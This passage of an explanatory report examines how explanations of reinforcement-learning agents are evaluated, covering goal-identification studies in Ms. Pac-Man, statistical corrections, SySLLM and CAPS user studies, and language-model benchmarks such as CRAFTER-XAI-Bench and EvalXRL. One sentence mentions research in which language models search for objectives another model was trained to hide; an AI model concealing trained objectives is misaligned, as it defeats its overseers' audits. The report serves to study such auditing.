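Psychologists who study how people read facial expressions face the same problem, since someone who answers "happy" to every face will recognise all the happy ones. *Shades of smiles*, a study of how people identify different types of smile, corrects for this with the *unbiased hit rate*. *Shades of smiles* multiplies the share of an item's appearances that people identified correctly by the share of their uses of that answer that were correct. If A is the number of correct identifications, B the number of times the item appeared and C the number of times people chose that answer, the rate is

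$$H_u = \frac{A}{B} \times \frac{A}{C} = \frac{A^2}{B \times C}$$

For "survive" with the next-action sentence, this is 46² / (100 × 144), or 0.15. The chance level is no longer 0.25, because it depends on how often people use each answer. *No smile like another*, another study of smiles, calculates it separately for each participant. The Ms. Pac-Man data have too few answers for that, only four per person and method, but pooling everyone gives a chance level of 0.25 × 0.36, or 0.09. For "survive" with DSE, the score is 0.35 and the chance level is 0.06, so the video's lead on this goal is much larger than in the raw scores of 58 and 46.

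Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is trying to survive or eat dots rather than die. The sentences may have added to the confusion. On nine of the 20 boards, agents with different goals had the same best action, so participants saw identical questions with different right answers. In five of those cases, the agents were the dot-eater and the survivor. If two of the four goals shared a sentence on each of the nine boards, even a perfect reader could expect to score no more than 89%. Participants also found some sentences baffling, complaining that the agent supposedly wanted to move right or down when a wall was in the way.

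Researchers can also see patterns in confusion tables that may not be there. With SARFA, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal. When the agent's goal was to lose a life, for instance, people most often answered that it was to eat dots. Towers and colleagues conclude that participants consistently misread the heat maps, because the parts of the screen that people think matter for a goal differ from those that matter to a neural network. They may be right, but guessing could easily produce the same pattern. If people choose at random among four answers, the most popular one will be wrong about three-quarters of the time for any one goal, and wrong for all four goals about a third of the time (0.75⁴ = 0.32). A chi-squared test of whether people's answers varied with the true goal gives a p-value of about 0.2 for SARFA's table and about the same for the next-action sentence.

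The mistakes with DSE are easier to believe because there was clearly something to see in the videos. For the dot-eating agent, 46 people chose "eat pills and ghosts" and only 41 gave the right answer. Ms. Pac-Man can hardly cross the maze without eating dots, so a few seconds of play may not show whether the dots are her goal or just on her way to a pill. For "lose a life", 28 people chose "eat pills and ghosts", perhaps because agents with either goal run towards ghosts.

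### Four hundred answers are not 400 people

The chance band assumed that the 400 answers were independent. They came from 100 people, and someone who understands the videos will tend to get several questions right. The published counts are enough to reconstruct how many people got each number of DSE questions right:

| Correct answers out of four | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9 | 24 | 23 | 33 | 11 |

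If everyone had the same 53% chance on every question, about five people would have got none right and eight would have got all four. The actual scores were more spread out, so people differed in how well they could use the videos.

A *clustered* standard error takes this into account by treating each person as one unit. In the version that suits this study, T_c is the number of questions that person c got right, m is the number of questions per person, and s̄ is the overall accuracy:

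$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \big(T_c - m\,\bar{s}\big)^2}$$

For DSE, the ordinary standard error is 2.5 points and the clustered one is 2.9, so the 400 answers give about as precise an estimate as 290 independent ones would. The correction is fairly small and should matter even less for methods near chance, because one person's four blind guesses are about as independent as guesses from four different people.

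The correction can be much larger, and it grows with the number of answers per person. In one of Miller's examples, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) describes a similar test with four options, in which 20 people gave 400 answers, split evenly between two methods. It compared the results with the 25% expected by chance, using a binomial test, which treats every answer as independent. With ten answers per person for each method, and if each person's answers were as similar to one another as for DSE, the true standard error would be about 1.4 times the ordinary one.

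Answers in the Ms. Pac-Man study are clustered by explanation and by agent as well as by participant. Five participants saw each explanation, so one misleading video could produce five wrong answers. More seriously, the study used only one trained agent for each goal. If the agent trained to eat dots happened to spend a lot of time near energy pills, all 100 or so answers about it would suffer, and recruiting more participants wouldn't help. Strictly speaking, the study measures how well people recognise four particular agents. Researchers would need several agents per goal to conclude much about the goals themselves.

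Treating each goal's score as a single measurement, instead of counting individual answers, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. DSE's scores of 41%, 69%, 58% and 45% then give a 95% interval of roughly 33% to 74%, and TRD's scores give 18% to 52%. These intervals are very wide because each method has only four scores, and they mix differences between goals with differences between agents. DSE's interval still lies entirely above 25%. TRD's does not, which makes sense because its lead comes from a single goal.

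### Confidence, ease and understanding

People are well *calibrated* if their confidence matches how often they are right. For example, when they say they are 80% sure, they should be right about 80% of the time. The survey used a five-point scale from "Very Unconfident" to "Very Confident". These labels don't correspond to percentages, so we can check only whether accuracy rises with confidence. The table merges the two lowest ratings and the two highest because few people chose the extremes.

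| Method | Unconfident | Neutral | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSE | 38% of 37 correct | 49% of 92 correct | 57% of 271 correct |
| TRD | 35% of 88 correct | 33% of 132 correct | 37% of 180 correct |
| Next-action sentence | 33% of 51 correct | 29% of 129 correct | 28% of 220 correct |
| SARFA | 18% of 97 correct | 25% of 115 correct | 24% of 188 correct |

DSE was the only method for which higher confidence went with noticeably better answers. Towers and colleagues report that, for the next-action sentence, accuracy fell as confidence rose, but this is mostly due to the lowest and highest confidence ratings, which had nine and 48 answers. Accuracy was flat at about 29% for the ratings in between.

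Participants felt confident about nearly half of their SARFA answers, though only 24% were right, which is no better than guessing. Across all four methods, they were confident 859 times and right in 38% of those cases. An engineer who confidently misread a heat map in this way would look for the wrong fault.

After the four questions for each method, participants also rated the method as a whole, from 1 to 5.

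| Method | Accuracy | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSE | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Next-action sentence | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| SARFA | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |
| TRD | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |

TRD came second in accuracy but last in every rating. The next-action sentence was rated almost as high as DSE for understanding, though its accuracy was 24 points lower. That isn't very surprising, since "the agent will move left" is clear. People may have rated how well they understood the explanation, even though the question was about the agent's goal.

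The result is similar among people who saw the same method. The 32 people who said TRD had helped them understand little or nothing were right 42% of the time, while the 40 who said they mostly or completely understood were right 32% of the time. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no evidence that people with higher ratings answered more accurately.

Participants' accuracy was more closely related to the time they took than to their confidence. Average confidence had a correlation of only 0.159 with accuracy, which could be chance in a group of 100. Total time had a correlation of 0.325. Towers and colleagues call this weak and don't conclude that time and accuracy are linked, but if the two were unrelated, a correlation this large would occur in only about one in a thousand such studies. Most people spent three to six minutes on the 16 questions, or about 11 to 22 seconds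 on each. Nearly all of those who took more than eight minutes scored above 35%. Some of the low scores may therefore be due to people rushing through the survey rather than to bad explanations.

### What the researchers would change

Towers and colleagues regret not including attention checks. Participants had to get at least one of two comprehension questions right at the start, and they answered another about each method before using it, but the researchers couldn't tell whether they were still reading carefully during the goal questions. The researchers would also write clearer instructions, since several people said they were confused by the task or the explanations. And they would ask more questions per method, perhaps by testing three methods instead of four. This should be feasible, because participants sped up from over 30 seconds on the first question to around 15 on the last, with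 no real change in accuracy.

The researchers' remaining concern is that the agents sometimes made poor moves, which are especially confusing when one of the possible goals is to lose. One participant couldn't tell whether an agent was trying to be eaten or was trying to escape and was "just a little bit rubbish". Training the agents for longer with a stronger algorithm would help, as would removing clips in which they clearly blunder.

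### The winner was a video of the agent playing

All four explanations start from a single board, so they are all local as this report uses the term, and the study can't show whether global explanations are better or worse than local ones. Adding a global method would also be difficult. A decision tree, for example, describes the whole agent, so four agents would provide only four trees to ask about, whereas DSE had 80 videos.

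The study does compare horizons, and the two methods that look many steps ahead came first and second. But this ranking is not good evidence that a longer horizon helps people identify goals. TRD's advantage over the next-action sentence came from "lose a life", where the minus sign helped. On the other three goals, participants gave 89 correct answers out of 299 with TRD, which forecasts the next 40 steps, and 89 out of 300 with the next-action sentence, which describes one move. With DSE they were right 56% of the time on the same goals, so something other than horizon must account for much of its lead.

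An obvious explanation is that DSE shows the agent playing. The study had no behaviour-only control, which would be a clip of the agent continuing from the board in the question. That clip might well do better than DSE's recording of a similar moment, because it would show the actual situation. If it did, searching for a similar moment would add nothing, and 53% would be roughly the score people can reach by watching an agent for a few seconds.

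The two methods that scored best are the lead author's own, and the thesis calls the other two baselines. One baseline is a sentence naming the next move, which nobody would expect to do well. The other, SARFA, is the only serious outside competitor, but it was never meant to reveal long-term goals. Towers had also already tested DSE in an earlier user survey, and afterwards changed how it measures the similarity between boards. The team published the anonymised answers and reported that people found TRD the hardest method to understand. None of this makes the scores wrong, but DSE has not yet been compared in this test with a strong alternative, such as HIGHLIGHTS clips or reward-decomposition bars.

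A follow-up study could show every participant the ordinary clip and also give some of them a TRD chart or a heat map. Developers can nearly always watch their agent, so they mainly need to know what an explanation adds to watching it.

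## Whether a correct guess shows a good explanation

A better-designed study could use several agents for each goal and include a control group that only watches them play. If people who saw a method's explanations named the right goal 70% of the time, against 50% for the control group, the explanations helped them answer. But researchers couldn't tell from the score whether the explanations helped because they were accurate or because they were wrong in a way that still pointed to the right goal.

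### The case for the test

A guess about an agent's goal can be checked against the goal the agent was trained on. Right answers are otherwise harder to find for reinforcement learning than for a classifier, which comes with labelled examples, because nobody has a list of the correct action for every state of a game. Towers and colleagues also argue that the test resembles debugging, where an engineer needs to know the agent's goal and how a particular decision serves it.

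They adopt a definition of explainability that requires both an accurate description of the model's inner workings and a presentation that people can understand. A high score in their test is good evidence that people understood something useful, but much weaker evidence that the description was accurate.

A test with right answers can also show when people like an explanation that doesn't help them answer correctly. In the Ms. Pac-Man survey, people's ratings did not predict their accuracy well. SySLLM, which uses a language model to summarise an agent's behaviour, provides a clearer example.

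### Most people preferred the text

Admoni and colleagues recruited 200 people to compare SySLLM's text with HIGHLIGHTS videos, and kept 192 after removing those who failed an attention check or finished implausibly fast. The researchers used three agents in a small grid world where the task was to unlock a door. One agent had a wide view of the room, another could see only a 3-by-3 patch, and the third moved at random.

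Participants first watched two minutes of play by one of the first two agents. They then saw a text summary and a video summary of that agent, one after the other, and 75.5% of them thought the text was better for understanding the agent's behaviour. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference, their average preference for the text was 5.97.

The researchers then gave each person one kind of summary, either text or video, and three clips of about 20 seconds. The person had to pick the clip that showed the agent in the summary, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. The paper shows the accuracies only as bars, but its odds ratios and chi-squared values match the following counts, assuming the ratios compare text with video.

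| Agent in the summary | Text | Video | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide view | 78 of 93 (84%) | 89 of 99 (90%) | 0.31 |
| Random | 49 of 93 (53%) | 59 of 99 (60%) | 0.41 |
| Short-sighted | 70 of 93 (75%) | 68 of 99 (69%) | 0.39 |

Across the three questions, people with the text were right 71% of the time and people with the video 73%. The margin of error for each row is about 10 to 14 percentage points, so one format may still be somewhat better. People strongly preferred the text, but those who had it were not clearly more accurate. For the short-sighted agent, people with the text were significantly more confident (p = 0.0008) without being significantly more accurate.

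The matching task favored video in one way and text in another. People with the video could compare one video with another, while people with the text had to imagine how the description would look on screen. But the prompt had told the language model to work out the agent's field of vision and comment on how random its actions were, and those are the two properties that distinguish the three agents.

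A correct match in this task also shows only that someone recognised how an agent behaves, not that they knew its goal. The wide-view and short-sighted agents had the same goal, to unlock the door in as few steps as possible, and the random agent had none.

### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

An explanation is *plausible* if it sounds right to the reader, and *faithful* if it matches what drives the policy. One of SySLLM's summaries shows that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. The summary, printed in full in the paper's appendix, describes the wide-view agent, which could see every cell in front of it. According to the summary, the agent's behaviour suggests "a limited perception range", which is true of the short-sighted agent instead. The summary also refers to 70 episodes, although the log contained 50. The prompt gave 70 as the maximum number of steps in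 an episode.

Most of the summary describes finding the key and heading for the door, which is enough to match it to a clip of a competent agent. A reader could therefore choose the right clip and still form a false belief about what the agent can see.

The language model had no access to the agent's network, so any reason in its text was inferred from the agent's behaviour. Some participants still thought the text showed the agent's inner workings. One wrote that the agent seemed to turn at random corners in the video and that the summary explained why. Another believed the text had revealed strategies and code the agent was using.

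In *From Actions to Words*, the published version of the work, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) checked for invented patterns by asking experts in reinforcement learning to watch two minutes of each agent's play and judge the claims in its summary. The experts accepted 84% of the claims on average, with half credit for partial matches. For one agent, every expert who assessed it rejected the claim that it "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". This method is useful for checking whether a summary describes what the agent does, but it can't establish why the agent does it, because the experts too saw only behaviour.

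False explanations can do harm if people find them convincing. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when they saw misleading explanations as when they saw truthful ones that revealed the bias. *XRL-Bench* (2024) warns that relying too much on human judgement can reward persuasive explanations over transparent ones. It therefore scores methods without people, using measures such as *fidelity*, which is how closely an explanation matches the model.

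Defenders of goal identification can rightly reply that persuasiveness alone doesn't help in a test with several equally common goals, because an explanation that convinces people of the wrong goal lowers the score. A method can beat chance over many agents only if its explanations contain some information about each agent's goal.

The information behind a correct guess can come from answer leakage instead of the policy. Researchers could check for leakage by changing the suspected source and keeping the behaviour the same. For SySLLM, they could keep the log of the door-opening agent but change the goal in the prompt to "pick up the key and keep it". If the summary then described keeping the key as the agent's goal, that goal would have come from the prompt.

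Conversely, a faithful explanation, such as an accurate heat map, can get a low score because it answers a different question. People can also learn nothing new from a true explanation. *CausalXRL* gives the example of a causal diagram for a strategy game, with an arrow from a player's attacking units to the enemy base. Anyone watching the game would already know that those units are meant to attack the base.

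*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) partly addresses this problem by scoring the goal, the next action and the intent behind the action separately. In one example, a rescue worker moves south because a nearby room contains rubble. An explanation that the worker is moving south to get closer to an unexplored room gets the action right but the intent wrong, and a test that scored only the action would count it as fully correct.

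### The usual goal is often the right answer

In the Ms. Pac-Man study, people who saw only the agent's next action tended to answer "survive" or "eat dots". Such expectations about the usual goal help more when that goal is correct more often.

Two hypothetical explainers show how large this effect can be. Usual Goal gives every agent's goal as eating dots. True Influences accurately shows what affected the agent's next action. People choose from four possible goals. They always believe Usual Goal, and with True Influences they pick the right goal 40% of the time, whichever goal that is.

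| Share of questions where "eat dots" is correct | Usual Goal | True Influences |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 25% | 25% | 40% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 70% | 70% | 40% |

Usual Goal wins easily in the last row, although it contains no information about any agent. A researcher could get such a mix by collecting agents from real projects, since most of those agents probably do roughly what their designers wanted.

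The remedy is to use each goal equally often, as Towers and colleagues did, or to calculate the accuracy for each goal and average the results with equal weight:

$$A_{\text{balanced}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} A_g$$

Here G is the number of goals and A_g is the accuracy for goal g. Usual Goal scores 100% for one goal and 0% for the other three, so its balanced accuracy is always 25%.

Balancing removes the advantage of naming the usual goal, but a truthful method can still score below Usual Goal. SARFA's heat maps scored 22.5% in the Ms. Pac-Man study, so Usual Goal would probably have scored slightly higher. This wouldn't show that Usual Goal is the better explanation, because when two methods both score close to chance, their ranking is very weak evidence about the quality of either.

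### Noticing a goal that is not on a list

People can also learn what to look for from a list of goals. Septon and colleagues gave participants similar hints by naming normal pills and power pills in the instructions as things an agent might prioritize. An engineer with a misbehaving agent doesn't get these hints.

Bayes' rule shows how much the list can help. It states that

$$\text{odds after the evidence} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

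The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose an agent trying to lose a life is nine times as likely to produce a certain explanation as an agent with any other goal. For a participant choosing among four equally likely goals, the explanation raises the odds of "lose a life" from 1:3 to 9:3, a probability of 75%. If an engineer initially thinks that only one agent in a hundred would have learned this goal, the explanation raises the odds from 1:99 to 9:99, a probability of only about 8%. The same explanation leads the participant to the right answer but leaves the engineer thinking that the agent probably isn't trying to lose a life.

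Researchers use lists of possible goals because they are easy to score. Asking people to describe the goal in their own words avoids giving hints, but someone has to decide which descriptions are correct. A reasonable compromise is to ask for a description first and show the list afterwards. Researchers could also add "none of these" to the list and leave the true goal out of some questions. People who only choose the least bad option would then do worse.

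### When the answer is printed on the explanation

In many tests of explanations, people answer questions about something the explanation displays. *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) reports a test with people of CAPS, a method that draws an agent's policy as a graph. CAPS groups similar states into nodes and describes each node in English. Arrows between the nodes show which actions the agent takes and how likely each one is. According to the abstract, people interpreted policies correctly 80% of the time with CAPS, compared with 10% for the next best method.

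The study used Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car in a valley has to reach a flag on the hill to the right. The engine is too weak for the car to drive straight up, so it has to rock back and forth to build up speed. The researchers showed each of 163 online workers a still image of the car, and gave all but one group a graph as well. People with a graph had to say which node matched the image. The researchers then told them the correct node and asked what the agent would probably do next.

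| Explanation | People | Right node | Right action | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Older graph without descriptions | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Older graph with pictures | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The figures for all participants are therefore 70% and 16%. The abstract gives 80% and 10%, which match the results for the 20 people in each group who took the longest. CAPS still has a large lead, but the abstract overstates it.

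Common sense can't explain that lead. The car has three possible actions, so random guesses would be right about a third of the time, but only one of the 33 people without a graph chose correctly. Most of them probably assumed that a car trying to go right would accelerate to the right.

But people could read both answers directly off the graph. If the image showed the car high on the left slope and moving slowly to the left, they could look for a node with that description, and then they only had to find its most probable arrow. The older graphs had no text, so part of the difference comes from the labels. Removing the labels from a CAPS graph and testing it again would show how much.

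As with a next-action test based on a decision tree, the result shows that people can read the graph, but not that they understood the agent, because they could read a graph of a completely different policy just as easily.

Liu and colleagues tested accuracy separately by running the agent for about 2,000 steps and counting how often its action matched the graph. CAPS did as well as the older methods or better in four of five environments. This kind of check makes the user study much more informative. If people read a fraction r of the actions correctly, and the graph matches the agent in a fraction f of the same cases, then the share of correct beliefs about the agent's actions is at least

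$$r + f - 1$$

With r at 0.87 and an assumed f of 0.70, people would be right about the agent at least 57% of the time. If f were only 0.20, that minimum would fall to 7%, even though people would read the graph just as well.

The second CAPS study has the same limitation. Students had to state how many steps the agent would need, how likely it was to fail from the start, and what it would do at a certain node. The graph gave an expected number of steps and a probability of failure for every node. In Mountain Car, 98% of the 44 students got the failure probability right. The study also measured students' confidence before and after they used the tool. Confidence rose for 68.2% of users according to the abstract, but for only 21 of the 44 (47.7%) according to the results table. The study had no control group, so some of these students might have become more confident just from spending time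 with the simulation.

A mathematical proof can sometimes replace a fidelity test. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe diagrams of the order in which a team of robots completes its tasks. They proved that each diagram agrees with every robot's recorded order and includes all of its tasks. They also report that the explanations improved people's answers in user studies. The proof covers only what the robots did in a recorded episode, so a diagram can match the record without showing why the robots chose that order.

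### From a test question to a real decision

People in a goal-identification study have to pay attention to the explanation because they have little other information. An operator with a job to do may ignore it. To test whether this matters, Buçinca and colleagues used a simulated AI that judged whether a meal's fat content exceeded a certain percentage and was wrong a quarter of the time.

The study compared two types of explanation. One showed four photographs of meals that the AI treated as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised. Everyone who was given explanations saw each type for 12 meals.

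In the first experiment, people knew the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. This is a *proxy task*, a simplified substitute for the system's real use. In the second experiment, a different group judged the fat content themselves, with the AI's recommendation to help. The researchers kept 183 of 200 recruits in the first experiment and 102 of 113 in the second, of whom 65 saw explanations.

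| | Predicting the AI's decision | Judging the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation that more people trusted | Photographs (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Explanation that more people preferred | Photographs (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Accuracy when the AI was mistaken, photographs | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI was mistaken, ingredients | 41% | 48% |

People's preferences reversed between the two tasks. In the second, they trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, even though the photographs better helped them catch the AI's mistakes (p = 0.01). Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the lists took more effort to check, so people busy judging meals simply accepted the recommendation.

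Objective scores were more reliable than opinions. Overall accuracy in the prediction task was 64% with each explanation, and the decision task also showed no significant overall difference. As a proxy, the prediction task failed to reveal the 15-point gap in cases where the AI was wrong. That is a serious omission, because catching mistakes is a major reason to keep a person involved. But the objective score did not rank the worse explanation higher, so the study is stronger evidence against relying on preferences than against proxy tasks with right answers.

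The explanations also had limited practical use. People judged 46% of the meals correctly without the AI, 68% with its recommendations, and 74% with recommendations and explanations. The AI was right 75% of the time, so someone who accepted every recommendation would have done about as well as the last group.

Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same setup and got the same main results, so the findings are unlikely to be due to chance. But the repeats used the same kind of task, so they can't show whether the pattern would hold for a robot or a game.

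A smaller study supports their idea about attention. Eleven people judged meals while saying their thoughts aloud, and eight preferred the photographs, as most people had in the prediction task. Talking through each decision may have made them study the explanations more closely. This gives some support for using goal identification to test debugging tools, because an engineer looking for a fault has a reason to study the explanation carefully. It gives less support for using it to test tools for an operator who has seconds to decide whether to take control.

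### Which claims the score can support

Someone can correctly identify an agent's goal without knowing how well the agent pursues it. In *GANterfactual-RL*, the Pac-Man agent that feared ghosts survived for 6,490 steps on average, while the agents that liked blue ghosts and power pills survived for 708 and 696. Someone who knew the three goals could work out that the agent that feared ghosts would last longest, but not that the other two would survive for almost the same time.

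| Claim | What it needs besides a goal-identification score |
|---|---|
| People like these can pick these agents' goals from this list | Nothing more, if the goals are balanced and the score is clearly above chance |
| The explanation adds something to watching the agent | A group that only watches |
| The explanation shows what drives the policy | A faithfulness check |
| People would notice an unintended goal | Questions where the true goal is not on the list |
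| People can predict what the agent will do | A next-action test in new situations, without the explanation |
| People will make better decisions | A test of those decisions, including cases where the agent is wrong |

The right faithfulness check depends on what the explanation describes. For a decision tree or a policy graph, researchers can count how often its actions match the agent's. For a heat map, they can alter the marked objects and see whether the agent's choice changes more than when they alter unmarked ones. They can compare a forecast of rewards with the rewards the agent later collects. If the explanation names a goal, they can test it the same way they would test an answer key, for example by moving the coin in CoinRun.

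## Tests with language models: prediction, repair and hidden objectives

A goal-identification study with several agents per goal and every useful control group would need hundreds of participants. Language models make larger tests feasible because they can read thousands of explanations and start each test with no memory of the last one. Researchers have asked them to predict an agent's behaviour from an explanation, planned to have them repair broken agents, and asked them to search for objectives that another model was trained to hide.

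### Predictions that the policy itself checks

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) introduced CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, a test of written explanations for agents in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. They trained three policies with different rewards. Diamond Seeker earns extra reward for diamond-related achievements, Item Hoarder earns extra reward for a large inventory, and Pacifist loses reward for attacking monsters. Each of the 41 scenarios combines one of these policies with a game state and a question, such as why the agent is collecting wood or when it will sleep.

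The score takes four steps:

1. A language model, the evaluator, reads the game state, the question and the explanation.
2. It writes five predictions. Each consists of a claim from the explanation, a change to the game state, and the action the agent should take after the change if the claim is true.
3. A program makes each change and runs the policy.
4. The faithfulness score is the share of the five predictions that match the policy's actions.

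Suppose the explanation is that the agent is chopping a tree because it has no wood. The evaluator might put six pieces of wood in the inventory and predict that the agent will walk away. If the agent keeps chopping, the prediction is wrong. The evaluator doesn't judge whether the explanation is true, because running the policy determines that. The test also works if the agent has learned a different goal from the one its rewards describe, which would make the answer key wrong in a goal-identification study.

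Kim and colleagues used the benchmark to test their own method, Faithful Agentic XAI (FAX). A language model first drafts an explanation using tools such as HIGHLIGHTS. It then splits the draft into claims and tests the doubtful ones on the policy, by editing the game state or looking for a change that alters the action. Finally, it rewrites the explanation without the claims that failed.

| Explanation | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Fluency |
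|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output of the tools | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Draft based on the tools | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Draft, reconsidered without new tests | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Draft with tested claims (FAX) | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

A language model also graded informativeness and fluency, but it gave FAX nearly the same grades as explanations that scored far lower on faithfulness. Asking the model that wrote an explanation to reconsider its draft didn't help. When Kim and colleagues started from identical drafts, testing the claims raised faithfulness by 0.22 more than reconsidering them did (95% interval 0.16 to 0.28).

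The benchmark's main weakness is that it tests each explanation on predictions drawn from that same explanation. For example, an explanation might make only one claim, that the agent sleeps when its energy is low, and that claim might be true. All five predictions could then be about energy and sleep, for a score of 1. A second explanation might cover the agent's whole plan but score 0.6 because only three of its five predictions come true. A reader could still learn more from the second one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest also testing every explanation on a fixed set of game states. They recommend reading faithfulness together with informativeness, too. Informativeness was 0.90 with and without FAX's tests, so there is no sign that FAX did better by producing less informative explanations.

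FAX may also have benefited because its own checks work like the benchmark, by editing the game state and running the policy. If a FAX explanation includes the fact that the agent moves left when it has no wood, the evaluator can turn that into a prediction that is certain to come true, which is a form of answer leakage. In a separate test on ordinary classifiers, Kim and colleagues gave such copied predictions only 0.3 of the normal weight, but they describe no similar discount for Crafter. Part of the rise from 0.20 to 0.46 may therefore come from explanations that repeat the results of FAX's checks. Those results are true and possibly useful, but repeating them is less of an achievement than helping a reader predict something new.

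The test on classifiers also shows how much an evaluator can get right from general knowledge. The classifiers predicted diabetes, reoffending and credit risk, and a random explanation would score about 0.5. A language model without tools, which never queried the classifiers, scored 0.74, ahead of FAX at 0.70, presumably because links such as the one between high glucose and diabetes are widely known. Kim and colleagues then removed the most important feature from each classifier and retrained it. FAX scored 0.71 on the new classifiers, while the model without tools fell to 0.60 according to the results table, or 0.68 according to the text. Giving the agents unusual goals guards against evaluators relying on general knowledge, as it does in tests with people.

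### Turning an explanation into a policy

Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, test explanations without a reader. Their program groups recorded states and lists the conditions under which the agent takes each action. For an agent that adjusts mobile-phone antennas, part of an explanation might be that it tilts an antenna up when the signal is weak and interference is below medium. The researchers then convert these conditions into rules that can control the antenna.

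The same condition may appear under several actions, so the rules need a way to choose. The weighting that worked best was

$$w = \frac{N_{ca}}{N_c}$$

where N_c is the number of recorded states that meet condition c, and N_ca is the number of those in which the agent took action a. If 200 states meet the condition and the agent tilted the antenna up in 150 of them, "up" gets a weight of 0.75. A state that meets none of the conditions is treated like the closest condition on the list.

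Terra and colleagues could then measure how many states the explanation covers, how often the rules choose the agent's action, and how much reward the rules earn when they replace the agent.

| Task | Actions that match the agent's | Performance of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 73% | 17% of the best result for this task |
| Driving a car out of a valley | 94% | Reached the flag in some episodes |
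| Antennas, two levels per feature | 70% | 0.544 per step (agent: 0.554) |
| Antennas, six levels per feature | 80% | 0.505 per step (agent: 0.554) |

The pole-balancing figures are averages over several settings. The rules matched nearly three-quarters of the agent's actions but still let the pole fall early, because a few mistakes at critical moments were enough to topple it. VIPER samples states from such moments more often for this reason. In the antenna task, the more faithful rules received less reward.

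Reward is therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation is accurate, especially for a bad agent. An accurate explanation of the Ms. Pac-Man agent that tries to lose a life should produce rules that get her killed quickly, so a high score would be a sign that the explanation was wrong. To test accuracy, researchers should check how close the rules' reward comes to the agent's own. The conversion also assumes a reader who applies about 20 conditions without mistakes, so it measures what the text contains rather than what a person would take from it.

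### Repairing a broken agent

An engineer may be able to predict every move of a faulty agent and still not know how to fix it. Rachum and colleagues therefore designed EvalXRL, the repair test mentioned earlier, in which a language model acts as a programmer. The model receives a deliberately broken agent and one explanation method, and has to improve the agent's performance. It can read the source code, run experiments, retrain the agent, and use the explanation method repeatedly with different settings to investigate possible faults. It has no internet access, and a separate system that it can't alter scores the result.

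The repair score compares the agent's performance P before and after the repair with that of an agent that never had the fault:

$$\text{score} = \frac{P_{\text{repaired}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{healthy}} - P_{\text{broken}}}$$

EvalXRL raises scores below 0 to 0 and lowers scores above 1 to 1. Suppose the healthy agent averages 40 points and the broken one 10. A repair that brings it up to 31 points has a score of 21/30, or 0.7. Whether that is good depends on two controls. In one, the programmer has no explanation method. In the other, it gets a plain description of the fault. With made-up numbers, the results might be:

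| What the programmer gets | Points after repair | Repair score | Gain over no method |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation method | 25 | 0.5 | – |
| Method A | 31 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| Method B | 19 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Description of the fault | 37 | 0.9 | +0.4 |

The agent improved with method B, but it would have improved more if the programmer had not seen the explanations. Rachum and colleagues predict that at least one method will do this kind of harm for at least one fault. They also expect that programmers who are told what the fault is won't always score 1, because a known fault can still be hard to fix.

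An accurate explanation can do harm if it draws attention to a symptom instead of the cause. One of the planned environments is a small grid with large treasures worth 10 points and small ones worth 1. Three of the planned faults could leave the agent hanging around the small treasures:

- The discount factor is 0.3 instead of 0.99.
- The reward for a large treasure is 1.5 instead of 10.
- Training cuts off high rewards, so both kinds of treasure count the same.

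With the first fault, a large treasure three steps away is worth only 10 × 0.3³, or 0.27, which is less than a small treasure within reach. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would be worth 9.7. A film would accurately show the agent collecting small treasures, and a programmer might respond by changing the rewards instead of the discount factor. In a goal-identification test, "collect small treasures" might be the best answer for all three agents, yet each needs a different repair.

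A programmer with the source code could also simply notice the 0.3, and a language model may remember common faults of this kind from its training data. The control without an explanation method is meant to account for both possibilities, since the programmer in the control has the same code and the same memory. Other planned faults leave no error in the code. For example, an agent that cools a data centre may have trained on summer weather and then have to work in winter.

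Rachum and colleagues published EvalXRL in August 2026 as a design without results, leaving the first trial to a follow-up paper. They plan at least six repairs for each combination of method and fault, and will set the final number after a pilot. Six would probably be too few. If repair scores had a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two groups of six would have a margin of error of about 0.34, and researchers could easily miss the harm done by method B. Reducing the margin to 0.2 would take about 17 repairs per group.

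### Whether a language model can stand in for a person

Rachum and colleagues argue that a method that fails with a language model is unlikely to help a person, but one that succeeds may still fail with people. They therefore call EvalXRL "a filter, not a substitute" until someone has compared language models with human readers.

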